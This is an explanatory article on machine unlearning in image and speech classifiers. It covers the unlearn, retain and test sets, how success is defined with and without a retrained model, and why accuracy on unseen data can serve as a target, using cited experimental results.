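# Judging machine unlearning by performance on unseen data

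## What is machine unlearning, and what is an unlearn set?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that a chosen part of its training data no longer influences it, while its performance on new data stays intact. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to Cao and Yang, who published one of the first systematic unlearning algorithms in 2015. Removing an example's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting a record from a database, because the model has no separate record of each example. During training, all the examples adjust the same set of numbers, and each adjustment depends on every earlier one, so nobody can subtract one example's share.

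Privacy law first motivated machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, argues that a developer who honours this right has to delete both the personal data in the training files and the influence of those data on the model, because models often memorise their training data. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Position*, expect AI regulation such as the EU's AI Act to create further uses for unlearning, provided researchers close some sizable gaps between current methods and what those uses need.

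Other requests concern copyright or harmful material. In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) mention GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that drew criticism for reproducing open-source code without attribution, and LAION-5B, an image dataset that went offline temporarily after child sexual abuse images were found in it. Mercuri and colleagues add cases where a developer learns after training that some of the data were wrong or that they bias the model.

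### Training, loss and the generalisation gap

Most unlearning experiments use classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and assign a probability to each possible label. A classifier's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right label.

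In a worked example from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a model gives the right label a probability of 0.1 on one input and 0.5 on another. The losses are −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 and −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, which average 1.50. Accuracy is coarser because it only counts how often the label with the highest probability is the right one. The model puts 0.6 on a wrong label for the first input and 0.5 on the right label for the second, so its accuracy is 50%.

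Gradient descent does the adjusting. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The training program moves all the parameters a small step the other way and repeats this over many batches of examples:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step.

A model can reach a low loss on its training data by learning a general pattern or by memorising the answers. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* compares two students who prepare for an exam with old papers. One memorises every answer, scores 100% on recycled questions and may be unable to answer a new one. The other learns patterns and scores about 90% on both recycled and new questions. Deep neural networks can fit every training example even when the labels are random, which is pure memorisation. Researchers therefore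 measure performance on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is how much better a model does on its training data than on unseen data from the same source.

The gap can be large. Shamsian and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The model correctly classified 96.1% of a random sample of its training photographs, but only 82.0% of the test photographs. Both groups come from the same collection, so the 14.1-percentage-point difference is an effect of training on those particular photographs.

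### The sets and the models

In an unlearning problem, the training data is divided into two sets. The *unlearn set*, which many papers call the forget set, contains the examples whose influence should be removed from the model. The *retain set* contains the examples whose influence may remain. A separate *test set* contains examples that were not used in training and is used to measure general performance.

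*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines the retain set as all the training data outside the unlearn set. In practice, it is often only the part of that data still available at the time of unlearning, and sometimes a substitute. For example, OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 on more than five million hours of audio that it has not released, so anyone else who wants to make the model unlearn something has to use a public collection such as LibriSpeech, which holds about a thousand hours.

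Judging unlearning involves three models. The *original model* is trained on all the data, before any unlearning. The *unlearned model* is the result of applying an unlearning method to the original model. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch without the unlearn set, so the removed examples cannot have influenced it. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, call retraining the gold standard, as most of the field does.

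Retraining is expensive, and Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. It also requires the full training data. Shamsian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on only their retain set, 10,000 photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection. Its test accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 69.8% for the original model. They list the result under "Retrain" but warn that it is an inappropriate baseline, since a model trained on so little data is a poor guide to what proper retraining would have produced.

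### Kinds of request

*Random unlearning* removes examples drawn at random from the training set. For instance, Shamsian and colleagues drew 5,000 photographs from ImageNet. Many similar photographs remain in the training set, so a retrained model would still classify many of the removed ones correctly. *Class unlearning* removes every training example of one category. A model retrained without any photographs labelled "goldfish" can't learn that label, so it would misclassify essentially all the goldfish. Some experiments fall between these two. Hayes and colleagues removed 200 random examples from one category of CIFAR-10 and kept the rest of the category.

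One person's data can fit either description. If someone asks to have forty holiday photographs erased from a general image collection, the request is close to random unlearning. But in some face-recognition systems each person is a category, and Shrishak takes an erasure request there to mean that the system should stop recognizing that person.

In a similar case from speech recognition, Shamsian and colleagues made a small version of Whisper unlearn a single LibriSpeech speaker. They set aside a tenth of that speaker's recordings to check that the effect carried over to audio outside the unlearn set. They wanted the model to fail on this voice, as it would have to for a user who had opted out of transcription. This goal goes beyond removing the influence of some recordings, because a good speech recogniser can also transcribe people whose voices were not in its training data.

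### Three aims, two of them in conflict

Hayes and colleagues list three aims that most work on unlearning shares. The unlearned model should resemble the retrained one, which is what it means to remove the data's influence, though researchers disagree about how to measure the resemblance. It should do about as well on the test set as the original model did. And the procedure should take less computation than retraining.

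Any two of three goals are easy to meet: removing the unlearn set's influence, keeping test performance, and using little compute. Retraining removes the influence and usually keeps test performance, but it takes as much compute as training from scratch. Leaving the original model alone takes no compute and keeps its performance, but the influence remains. Wrecking the parameters takes little compute and removes the influence of the unlearn set along with everything else the model learned. In Shamsian and colleagues' comparison, a method called FISHER, which adds noise to the parameters, failed in both of these last two ways. On CIFAR-10 it left test accuracy at 10.2%, about what guessing among ten categories would yield. On ImageNet it did almost nothing, lowering a ResNet-18's accuracy on the unlearn set from 79.0% to 78.9%.

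The conflict between removing influence and keeping performance is easiest to see in *gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning method. It takes the training step and flips the sign, using only the loss on the unlearn set, L<sub>u</sub>:

θ ← θ + η∇L<sub>u</sub>(θ)

Each step makes the model worse on the unlearn set. The trouble is that the same parameters serve all the other inputs as well.

In an artificially small example, a model has one parameter, w, and gives every photograph with a certain set of features the probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>) of showing a cat. The training data contain ten such photographs, all of cats, and training has brought w to 2, so each gets a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Two of the ten must now be unlearned. Retraining on the other eight would lead to nearly the same w, since they carry the same information. Gradient ascent on the two photographs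 instead lowers w. When their loss reaches 2.30, w is about −2.2, and the model gives all ten photographs, and any new cat photograph with the same features, a 10% chance of showing a cat.

A large network has more room to treat one photograph differently from the next, but the damage still shows. Shamsian and colleagues ran gradient ascent on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger ViT, with these average accuracies before and after:

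| Classifier and request | Unlearn set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random | 79.0% → 69.9% | 69.8% → 62.5% |
| ViT, random | 94.3% → 24.2% | 81.1% → 21.1% |
| ResNet-18, one class | 91.8% → 22.5% | 69.8% → 66.1% |
| ViT, one class | 98.1% → 0.4% | 81.1% → 76.5% |

In random unlearning, accuracy on the unlearn set and general performance fell together. This was clearest with the ViT. Its accuracy on the unlearn set only had to fall to about 81% to match the test set, but gradient ascent pushed it far lower and reduced general performance too. Results also varied between runs, by 13 or 14 points either way. Class unlearning did less harm, probably because a network can suppress one label without affecting the others much.

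Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, attribute the pattern to statistical dependence. A randomly drawn unlearn set looks just like the test data, so a procedure that lowers performance on one will lower it on the other. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, most ascent runs either barely changed the model or broke it. A few runs seemed to unlearn ten random examples, but only with the right step size and stopping point, which an experimenter could not have known without retrained models to compare against. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, warns of the same danger in language models, where unconstrained ascent can shift the parameters far enough to degrade a model's general usefulness.

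The common remedy is to add ordinary gradient descent on the retain set. With that addition, the ViT in the random experiment ended at 78.8% accuracy on the unlearn set and 72.2% on the test set. This is far better than ascent alone, but test accuracy is still nine points below the original. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also describes using a smaller step for ascent than for descent as a further precaution.

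Zhao and colleagues show why combining ascent with descent does not in general arrive at the retrained model. Write the training loss as R + F, where F is the unlearn set's share and R is the rest. Retraining minimises R, while the combined method minimises R − ρF, where the positive number ρ sets the strength of the ascent. The two goals would be the same if ρ were zero, but then there would be no ascent. Ascent rewards the model for getting the unlearn set wrong, whereas retraining only stops rewarding it for getting the set right. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved that the combined method can finish further from the retrained model than the original model was.

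To reduce the interference, Shamsian and colleagues propose a method called OrthoGrad. Before each step, it removes from the unlearn set's gradient every component that lines up with the gradient of any retained example in the current batch. To a first approximation, the ascent then leaves the loss on those examples unchanged. In the random ViT experiment, the model scored 81.0% on the unlearn set and 78.2% on the test set after unlearning with OrthoGrad.

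Several other families of methods do without ascent on the loss, or use it differently:

- *Fine-tuning on retained data* continues ordinary training on the retain set alone and counts on the influence of the unlearn set to fade, which it did only slightly in the random ViT experiment (from 94.3% to 90.0%).
- *Teacher-student methods* such as SCRUB use the original model as a teacher, and train a student to match its outputs on the retain set and to depart from them on the unlearn set.
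- *Newton-style methods* use second derivatives of the loss to estimate where retraining would have ended and move the parameters there in one step; Zhao and colleagues note that they often do not scale to large models.
- *Sharded training* divides the data into parts before training and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion request means retraining only the model whose part held the example. This is exact, but Hayes and colleagues point out that each part has to be large enough to train an accurate model, and that requests spread over many parts can cost as much as retraining on everything.

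## What counts as success when the model cannot be retrained?

Except for sharded training, these methods produce a model that may not resemble the retrained one, so researchers must decide how much resemblance counts as success. The strictest definition requires unlearning to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. A looser one allows a small, stated difference in those probabilities. The loosest compares only the models' outputs.

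### Exact unlearning

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The results of retraining therefore follow a probability distribution, and unlearning is exact when its results follow the same distribution.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave this idea a formal definition. One of them had received an email from UK Biobank, a medical database with half a million participants, saying that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data. Write D for the training data, U for the unlearn set, D∖U for the data that remain, A for the training procedure and M for the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and every U,

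M(A(D), D, U) and A(D∖U) have the same distribution.

Ginart and colleagues stated this definition for one example at a time, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) uses it for whole sets. Retraining meets the definition automatically, so the hard part is meeting it with less computation.

For some simple models, a program can quickly work out what retraining would produce, but deep networks have no comparable shortcut. Suppose the "model" is the average of the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 3, which is 2.25. To unlearn the 4, a program multiplies the average by four, subtracts 4 and divides by three. The result is 1.67, exactly the average of the other three numbers. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) extended this method to any learning algorithm that needs only a few sums over the data. Cao and Yang rebuilt Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, so that it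 stored those sums. Retraining it took more than a day, while subtracting one example from the sums took less than a second. Ginart and colleagues made a clustering algorithm round off its cluster centres, so that most deletions left the centres unchanged and needed no recalculation. Their two deletion methods were on average more than 100 times faster than retraining.

### Approximate unlearning

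Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the requirement. They took their tolerance from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a computation's result can reveal about any one person's data. For the removal of a single example x, they require both of these:

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ

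P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) + δ

The symbols new to these lines are:

- P is a probability, taken over the randomness in training and unlearning.
- T is any set of possible models, such as all those that misclassify a certain photograph. The inequalities have to hold for every such set.
- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 the factor e<sup>ε</sup> is 1, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.11.
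- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for rare events that break the limit on the ratio.

When ε and δ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning. The first line prevents the method from often producing models that retraining would almost never produce, and the second prevents it from failing to produce models that retraining often produces.

Suppose that 10% of retrained models would misclassify a certain photograph. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the tolerance allows between 8.1% and 12.1% of unlearned models to misclassify it. The tolerance also limits the attacker described by Hayes and colleagues, who receives a model and has to guess whether its owner retrained it or used an unlearning method. If the two cases are equally likely, no attacker can be right more than 53% of the time at these settings. At ε = 1 the limit rises to 73%, which is much weaker protection.

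It is not enough for the unlearned model's parameters to be close to the retrained model's, as Guo and colleagues show using a linear model with a separate weight for each training example. Every weight starts at zero and changes only if its example is in the data. An unlearning method that shrinks a deleted example's weight to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weights can still tell that the example was there.

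*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition to cover removing many examples at once, and also changes the comparison. Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a freshly retrained one, but Sekhari and colleagues first run the retrained model through the unlearning method with a request to delete nothing. Any random noise the method adds then appears on both sides of the comparison, so the original training does not have to be random, and a model that never receives a deletion request loses no accuracy to noise.

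Proofs that a method meets these definitions exist mostly for simple models. For linear classifiers, Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss during training and answer a deletion request with one Newton-style step. The step leaves a small error that could reveal the removed example, and the random term hides that error. Sekhari and colleagues' guarantees cover convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global one. Neither result covers deep networks. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that researchers commonly rely on experiments for deep networks because they have no such guarantees.

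### Similar outputs

In 2015, Cao and Yang called unlearning complete if the unlearned system gives the same prediction as a retrained system on every possible input. In their experiments, they measured completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two systems agree. Three of their four systems reached 100%, and the fourth, a spam filter for social networks, reached 99.4%. Two systems also count as agreeing when they make the same mistake, such as labeling the same harmless message as spam.

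Comparing only predicted labels can miss large differences between two models. If one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.60, both predict that label, but their losses are 0.01 and 0.51. An unusually low loss is one sign that a model was trained on the example, so later researchers have also compared the models' probabilities or the kinds of mistakes they make.

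Goel and colleagues proved that two networks can have almost identical parameters and test error and still differ greatly in other ways. One may resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs while the other fails, or one may be much less accurate for one group of people than for another. An evaluation that compares only parameters and test error would miss these differences.

### Why the comparison is usually out of reach

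All three definitions refer to a retrained model, but cost alone can rule out retraining a large model. The research group Epoch AI once projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the group's estimates with data up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times the estimate for GPT-4. In these estimates, each run's cost includes only a share of the hardware's price, based on how much of the hardware's working life the run used, so buying the hardware would cost more.

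Denain and Wu point out that the final run comes after a long series of experiments and that developing a model costs much more than the final run alone. Retraining would repeat only the final run, so the lower figure applies here, but a developer might have to pay it again with each new deletion request. Each retraining would also produce more emissions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the emissions from training the language model Grok 4 at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

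One retrained model would still not be enough to test the probabilistic definitions, because they compare distributions. In the earlier example, 10% of retrained models would misclassify the photograph, and the tolerance allowed a difference of about two percentage points. An estimate based on 100 retrained models has a standard error of three points, so 100 retraining runs could not show whether the unlearning method had stayed within the limit even for this one photograph, and the definition covers every possible set of models. Goel and colleagues call comparing whole distributions intractable. In practice, most researchers who retrain compare the unlearned model with a single retrained one.

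Often the training data are unavailable as well. Shamsian and colleagues designed OrthoGrad for this situation, and their main example is Whisper large-v3, whose training audio has not been released. Even the developer may no longer have the data. Sekhari and colleagues mention that privacy rules may restrict how long a company can store raw user data.

Retraining on whatever data remains is a poor substitute for full retraining. Shamsian and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It classified 95.9% of those photographs correctly but only about 6% of the test set, so it had largely memorised its training data. The ViT did even worse on the test set, at 3.4%.

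Such a model is also misleading as a standard of comparison. In another experiment, Shamsian and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used similar photographs from ImageNet as the retain set. These were the average results for random unlearning:

| Model | Unlearn set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1% | 82.0% |
| "Retrained" on the substitute data | 30.0% | 30.5% |
| SCRUB | 40.2% | 38.6% |
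| OrthoGrad | 81.0% | 68.4% |

If unlearning methods were judged by how close they come to the retrained model, SCRUB would easily beat OrthoGrad, even though SCRUB cut the original test accuracy by more than half.

A better unlearning method cannot always make up for missing data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the unlearn set, as plain gradient ascent does. One of its examples is a learner that sorts numbers into negative and positive and puts the boundary at the smallest positive example. The boundary is 3 whether the positive examples are 3, 5 and 8 or 3, 9 and 12. Retraining without the 3 would move the boundary to 5 in the first case and to 9 in the second. The unlearning method receives the same input in both cases, the boundary 3 and the deleted 3, so it cannot give the right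 answer in both.

For one standard type of linear classifier, Radić and colleagues proved that no method using only the model and the unlearn set can keep ε below any fixed limit for all datasets and requests while also keeping the model useful. A model that stored its entire training set would avoid this problem, but it would also hold the data that people may ask to have deleted. The result covers the worst case, so a method may still come close to retraining on a particular dataset.

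### Is retraining the right standard?

Some researchers doubt that resemblance to a retrained model would prove that unlearning had succeeded, even if retraining were always possible. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out that a training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 therefore produce the same step as two examples with gradients of 2 each. A developer could go through a training log and try to replace every batch that contains the example to be removed with another batch that produces nearly the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The forged log leads to the same parameters without using the example, so training without the example could have produced the original, unchanged model.

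They compare the situation to a Lego castle built from friends' bricks. One friend wants a brick back, and another has lent an identical brick that is still in the box. The builder can give the first friend the spare and leave the castle standing. Whether the first friend's brick is still "in" the castle then depends on how the castle was built, which can't be determined by inspecting it.

Goel and colleagues argue, conversely, that a model can differ from the retrained one and still be free of the unlearn set's influence. Even apart from chance, retraining has no single outcome, because a developer may change the training procedure and still use only the permitted data. Goel and colleagues count the result of any such procedure as a correct solution. Their extreme example is an untrained network with random parameters. It contains no information about the unlearn set, but it would fail a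 comparison of parameters or outputs because it is very far from any sensible retrained model.

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, sum up the two arguments by saying that matching a retrained model's parameters is neither sufficient nor necessary for unlearning. The objections are weaker against the definitions of Ginart, Guo and Sekhari than against comparisons of individual models, because those definitions fix the training procedure, including the random choice of batches. Under a fixed procedure, a run would be extremely unlikely to select the same batches that someone had picked by hand. Thudi and colleagues answer that the owner could also adjust how often each batch comes up until the distributions match. But that changes the procedure, so their answer matters most to an outside auditor, who can see the model but not how the owner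 made it. The untrained network passes on removal but fails completely on performance, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

### Defining success by procedure or by purpose

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. On this view, a developer has unlearned an example if they ran an algorithm that removes its effect, and an auditor can check only that they ran it. Sharded training fits this description well. A training log is not enough evidence, because the developer can use the original log to forge a new one. Thudi and colleagues instead suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a program ran as reported. This is a sound answer for a regulator, but a researcher can't use it to tell which of two approximate methods removed more of an example's effect.

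Kurmanji and colleagues define success by purpose. They argue that "forgetting" means different things in different applications, and they set out three goals, each with its own desired error on the unlearn set:

| Goal | What is in the unlearn set | Desired error on it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing bias | Examples whose labels reflect unwanted behaviour | As high as possible |
| Resolving confusion | Examples with wrong labels | High, counted against the wrong labels |
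| Privacy | Data that a person wants deleted | As high as the retrained model's, and no higher |

In the first case, the model should never give the labels it learned from those examples. It does not matter whether someone can tell that unlearning took place.

Removing the confusion caused by mislabelled data can require the model to get better at its task. Goel and colleagues imagine two easily separated categories, with half the training examples of each labelled as the other. A neural network can memorise nearly all these labels, but its accuracy on correctly labelled test data will be close to 50%, which is chance. If the developer removes the mislabelled half and retrains, test accuracy should be far higher, so an unlearning method that only preserved the original test accuracy would have failed. Goel and colleagues infer that unlearning methods sometimes need to be able to learn.

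To protect privacy, the error on the unlearn set should be neither too low nor too high. If it is too low, the model probably still retains information about the examples, but an error that is too high makes them stand out. Suppose a retrained model would correctly classify 80% of a person's deleted photographs. If the unlearned model gets nearly all of them wrong while doing well on everyone else's, its errors effectively mark them as deleted. An attacker could exploit this with a *membership inference attack*, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data.

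A person's motive for unlearning does not always determine the target error. The speaker who opts out of transcription wants privacy, but the target error is the same as for removing bias. Class unlearning often has that target too. For unlearning random examples to protect privacy, the natural target is the retrained model's error.

### What can be measured without a retrained model?

When the goal is to remove bias or resolve confusion, a developer can do much of the checking by counting how often the unlearned model still gives the unwanted or wrong labels. Privacy is harder to check because the unlearned model's error should match that of a retrained model, which the developer doesn't have.

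The developer can still measure how the original and unlearned models perform on the unlearn set, the retain set and the test set. They can also run a membership inference attack to see whether the unlearn set can still be distinguished from unseen data. Hayes and colleagues warn that the failure of a weak attack proves little, and argue that researchers have often used attacks far weaker than the best available. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) takes a more theoretical approach, replacing the comparison with retraining by a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test. Together with a limit on lost performance, this condition implies approximate unlearning.

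Shamsian and colleagues estimate a retrained model's accuracy on the unlearn set without retraining a model. They use the original model's accuracy on the test set instead, because in both cases the model is evaluated on data it was not trained on.

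## Why should performance on the unlearn set match performance on unseen data?

Shamsian and colleagues follow Cotogni, Bonato and colleagues (2023), who used the same estimate in *DUCK*. Their unlearning method pulls the model's internal representation of each unwanted example towards the nearest wrong category. Cotogni and colleagues reason that examples a model has properly forgotten are "never-seen-data" to it, so its accuracy on them should be about the same as on the test set.

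The *unseen-data proxy* is the rule that unlearning has succeeded when performance on the unlearn set matches performance on unseen data. For random unlearning it gives the developer a *target*, normally the original model's test accuracy. This number stands in for the retrained model's accuracy on the unlearn set, and two steps connect them:

retrained model on the unlearn set ≈ retrained model on the test set ≈ original model on the test set

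The two approximations can fail independently. The first holds because the retrained model has seen neither set. The second holds if removing a small part of the training data hardly changes test accuracy.

### Two sets the retrained model has never seen

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. Suppose 5,000 training photographs are chosen at random as the unlearn set, and a model is retrained on the other 45,000. This is like shuffling all 60,000 photographs and dividing them into training, unlearn and test sets. The retrained model has seen neither the unlearn set nor the test set, so there is no reason to expect it to do better on one than on the other.

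In symbols, let h be the retrained model, and let every example, a photograph x with its label y, be an independent draw from one source. The model h depends only on the retain set and on the random choices made in training. No example in the unlearn set or the test set helped to produce h, so for all of them the probability that h gives the right label is the same number:

p = P(h(x) = y)

The expected accuracy on a set is the average of these probabilities over its examples, which is p for both sets, whatever their sizes. The argument does not require h to be a good classifier, and it also works for the average loss or any other score computed one example at a time. It does not work for the original model, because that model's parameters depend on the unlearn set.

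The derivation relies on these assumptions:

- *Random choice.* Nobody picked the unlearn set for what the examples show or for how the model handles them. Class unlearning breaks this assumption, and one person's request can break it too if their photographs are unusual.
- *One source.* The test set comes from the same source as the training data, and its labels are equally reliable.
- *The same measurement.* Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, a comparison of 18 unlearning methods, randomly cropped and flipped CIFAR photographs during training but not during testing. A developer who measured accuracy on cropped versions of the unlearn set and plain versions of the test set would be comparing two different tasks.
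- *No other contact.* If a developer picks the learning rate that gives the best test accuracy, the test set has influenced the model a little and the test accuracy is slightly too high. Near-duplicates can cause the opposite error. If nine photographs of a dog are in the retain set and a tenth is in the unlearn set, the retrained model has help with the tenth that it lacks for a test set of other dogs.

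Some researchers did retrain their models, and their results can be used to check the claim. Cotogni and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred categories) and TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 categories). They used ten different draws for each collection. Shamsian and colleagues ran one CIFAR-10 experiment with the full retain set and averaged over three draws. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) has a comparable result for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and *Challenging Forgets* (2024) has one for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. The table gives the retrained models' accuracies in per cent and the differences in percentage points.

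| Retrained model | Unlearn set | Test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Shamsian and colleagues | 82.09 | 82.60 | −0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, Cotogni and colleagues | 84.56 | 84.13 | +0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, Cotogni and colleagues | 76.87 | 77.27 | −0.40 |
| TinyImageNet, Cotogni and colleagues | 63.24 | 63.45 | −0.21 |
| SVHN, *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* | 95.34 | 96.10 | −0.76 |
| ResNet-50, *Challenging Forgets* | 94.44 | 94.17 | +0.27 |

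All the differences are below one point. Before unlearning, Cotogni and colleagues' models scored higher on the unlearn set than on the test set, by 11.0 points on CIFAR-10, 22.4 on CIFAR-100 and 16.8 on TinyImageNet. Cadet and colleagues, who round to whole percentages, found the same pattern with ResNet-18 on five datasets. On UTKFace, where the task is to guess a person's age group from a photograph, the original model scored 100% on the unlearn set and 76% on the test set. The retrained model scored 75% and 76%.

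Performance on the unlearn set also matches performance on unseen data when the retrained model is a bad classifier. When Shamsian and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it scored 60.4% on the unlearn set and 61.0% on the test set. Their retrained ImageNet model scored under 6% on the test set and did equally badly on the unlearn set. These scores would not be useful as targets, but both sets were still unseen data for the retrained models.

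### How far apart chance can push the two accuracies

Two sets with the same expected accuracy will rarely have exactly the same measured accuracy. If a model has probability p of being right on each example, its measured accuracy on n examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.82, that is 0.54 percentage points for an unlearn set of 5,000 and 0.38 points for a test set of 10,000. For the difference between the two accuracies, the variances add:

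√(0.82 × 0.18 × (1/5,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.0067

The standard deviation of the difference is therefore about 0.67 points. Roughly one retrained model in three would show a larger difference than that by chance, and one in twenty would show more than 1.3 points.

Averaging over several draws reduces only the error from the choice of unlearn photographs, because the test photographs stay the same. With ten draws, about 0.4 points of uncertainty would remain for Cotogni and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result. Their three differences and Shamsian and colleagues' are all about one standard deviation or less, which is what chance would produce. The SVHN difference is harder to explain by chance, because accuracy varied between runs by only 0.24 points on the unlearn set and 0.10 on the test set. The SVHN test photographs may be a little easier than the training photographs.

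Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved a general limit on the chance difference. They treat the test accuracy as if it were exactly p, which amounts to assuming an unlimited test set. For an unlearn set of n random examples and any gap ε,

P(|accuracy on the unlearn set − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>

With 5,000 examples, the probability of a gap of two points or more is at most 3.7%. The actual probability at p = 0.82 is closer to 0.02%. The 3.7% limit is much higher because it has to hold for every possible p.

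In their ImageNet experiments on random unlearning, Shamsian and colleagues treat the target as reached when accuracy on the unlearn set is at most 0.5 points above it. They used 5,000 unlearn photographs, and the standard ImageNet evaluation set has 50,000. At the original ResNet-18's test accuracy of about 70%, the difference in accuracy between two sets of these sizes has a standard deviation of 0.68 points. Even if both approximations behind the proxy were exact, a retrained model would exceed the tolerance nearly one time in four. The tolerance is still useful as a common criterion for different methods, but missing it by half a point doesn't show that a model failed to unlearn.

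Small requests are much harder to judge. If someone asks a developer to erase forty photographs, the standard deviation at 82% accuracy is about six points, and each photograph moves the accuracy by 2.5 points. If the result were 90%, the developer could not tell whether the model still retained information from the photographs or this batch was just easy.

### Does retraining leave test accuracy unchanged?

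The target is the original model's test accuracy, so the proxy also works only if retraining leaves test accuracy about the same. For that, the unlearn set must be a small share of the training data, its examples must be typical, and the developer would have to retrain with the same setup, including the kind of network, learning rate and number of passes through the data. In Goel and colleagues' example of mislabelled data, retraining without that data raises test accuracy sharply, but such a large change is unlikely when the unlearn set is chosen at random.

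This approximation has been less accurate. The last column of the table shows the gap between the target and the number it approximates, the retrained model's accuracy on the unlearn set.

| Data and source | Original model, test set | Retrained model, test set | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Shamsian and colleagues | 81.97 | 82.60 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, Cotogni and colleagues | 88.54 | 84.13 | +3.98 |
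| CIFAR-100, Cotogni and colleagues | 77.23 | 77.27 | +0.36 |
| TinyImageNet, Cotogni and colleagues | 68.08 | 63.45 | +4.84 |
| CIFAR-10, Cadet and colleagues | 85 | 87 | −2 |
| CIFAR-100, Cadet and colleagues | 56 | 55 | +1 |

In two of Cotogni and colleagues' three experiments, the target was four to five points too high. On CIFAR-10, a model that met the target exactly would classify about 200 more of the 5,000 unlearn photographs correctly than the retrained model did. In Cadet and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the target was too low, so a model that met it would make mistakes on the unlearn set that a retrained model would not.

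Sampling error cannot explain a difference of four points. Both models were tested on the same 10,000 photographs, so part of the chance error in the difference cancels. Even if none of it did, the standard deviation of that error would be only about half a point. The retrained CIFAR-10 models also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points.

The size of the unlearn set, a tenth of the data, probably explains only a small part of the 4.4 points of accuracy that Cotogni and colleagues' model lost. Shamsian and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of its effect. Their ResNet-18 had a test error of 39.0% after training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 17.4% after training on the full retain set of about 45,000. If the error falls as a power of the amount of data between those two points, the power is about 0.37, and removing a tenth of the data should raise the error by about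 4% of its value. Cotogni and colleagues' original model had an error of 11.5%, so removing a tenth of the data should have raised it by about half a point. For the removal to explain the whole loss, doubling the data would have to cut the error to about an eighth, which is implausible.

Other results suggest that size was not the main cause. The CIFAR-100 models lost the same share of their data with no drop in test accuracy, and accuracy rose in Cadet and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Cotogni and colleagues also retrained CIFAR-10 models without one whole category, again a tenth of the data. Test accuracy on the remaining categories was 88.05%, compared with 88.64% for the original. This comparison is less direct because the other nine categories kept all their photographs, but it shows that retraining could produce a model of about 88% accuracy.

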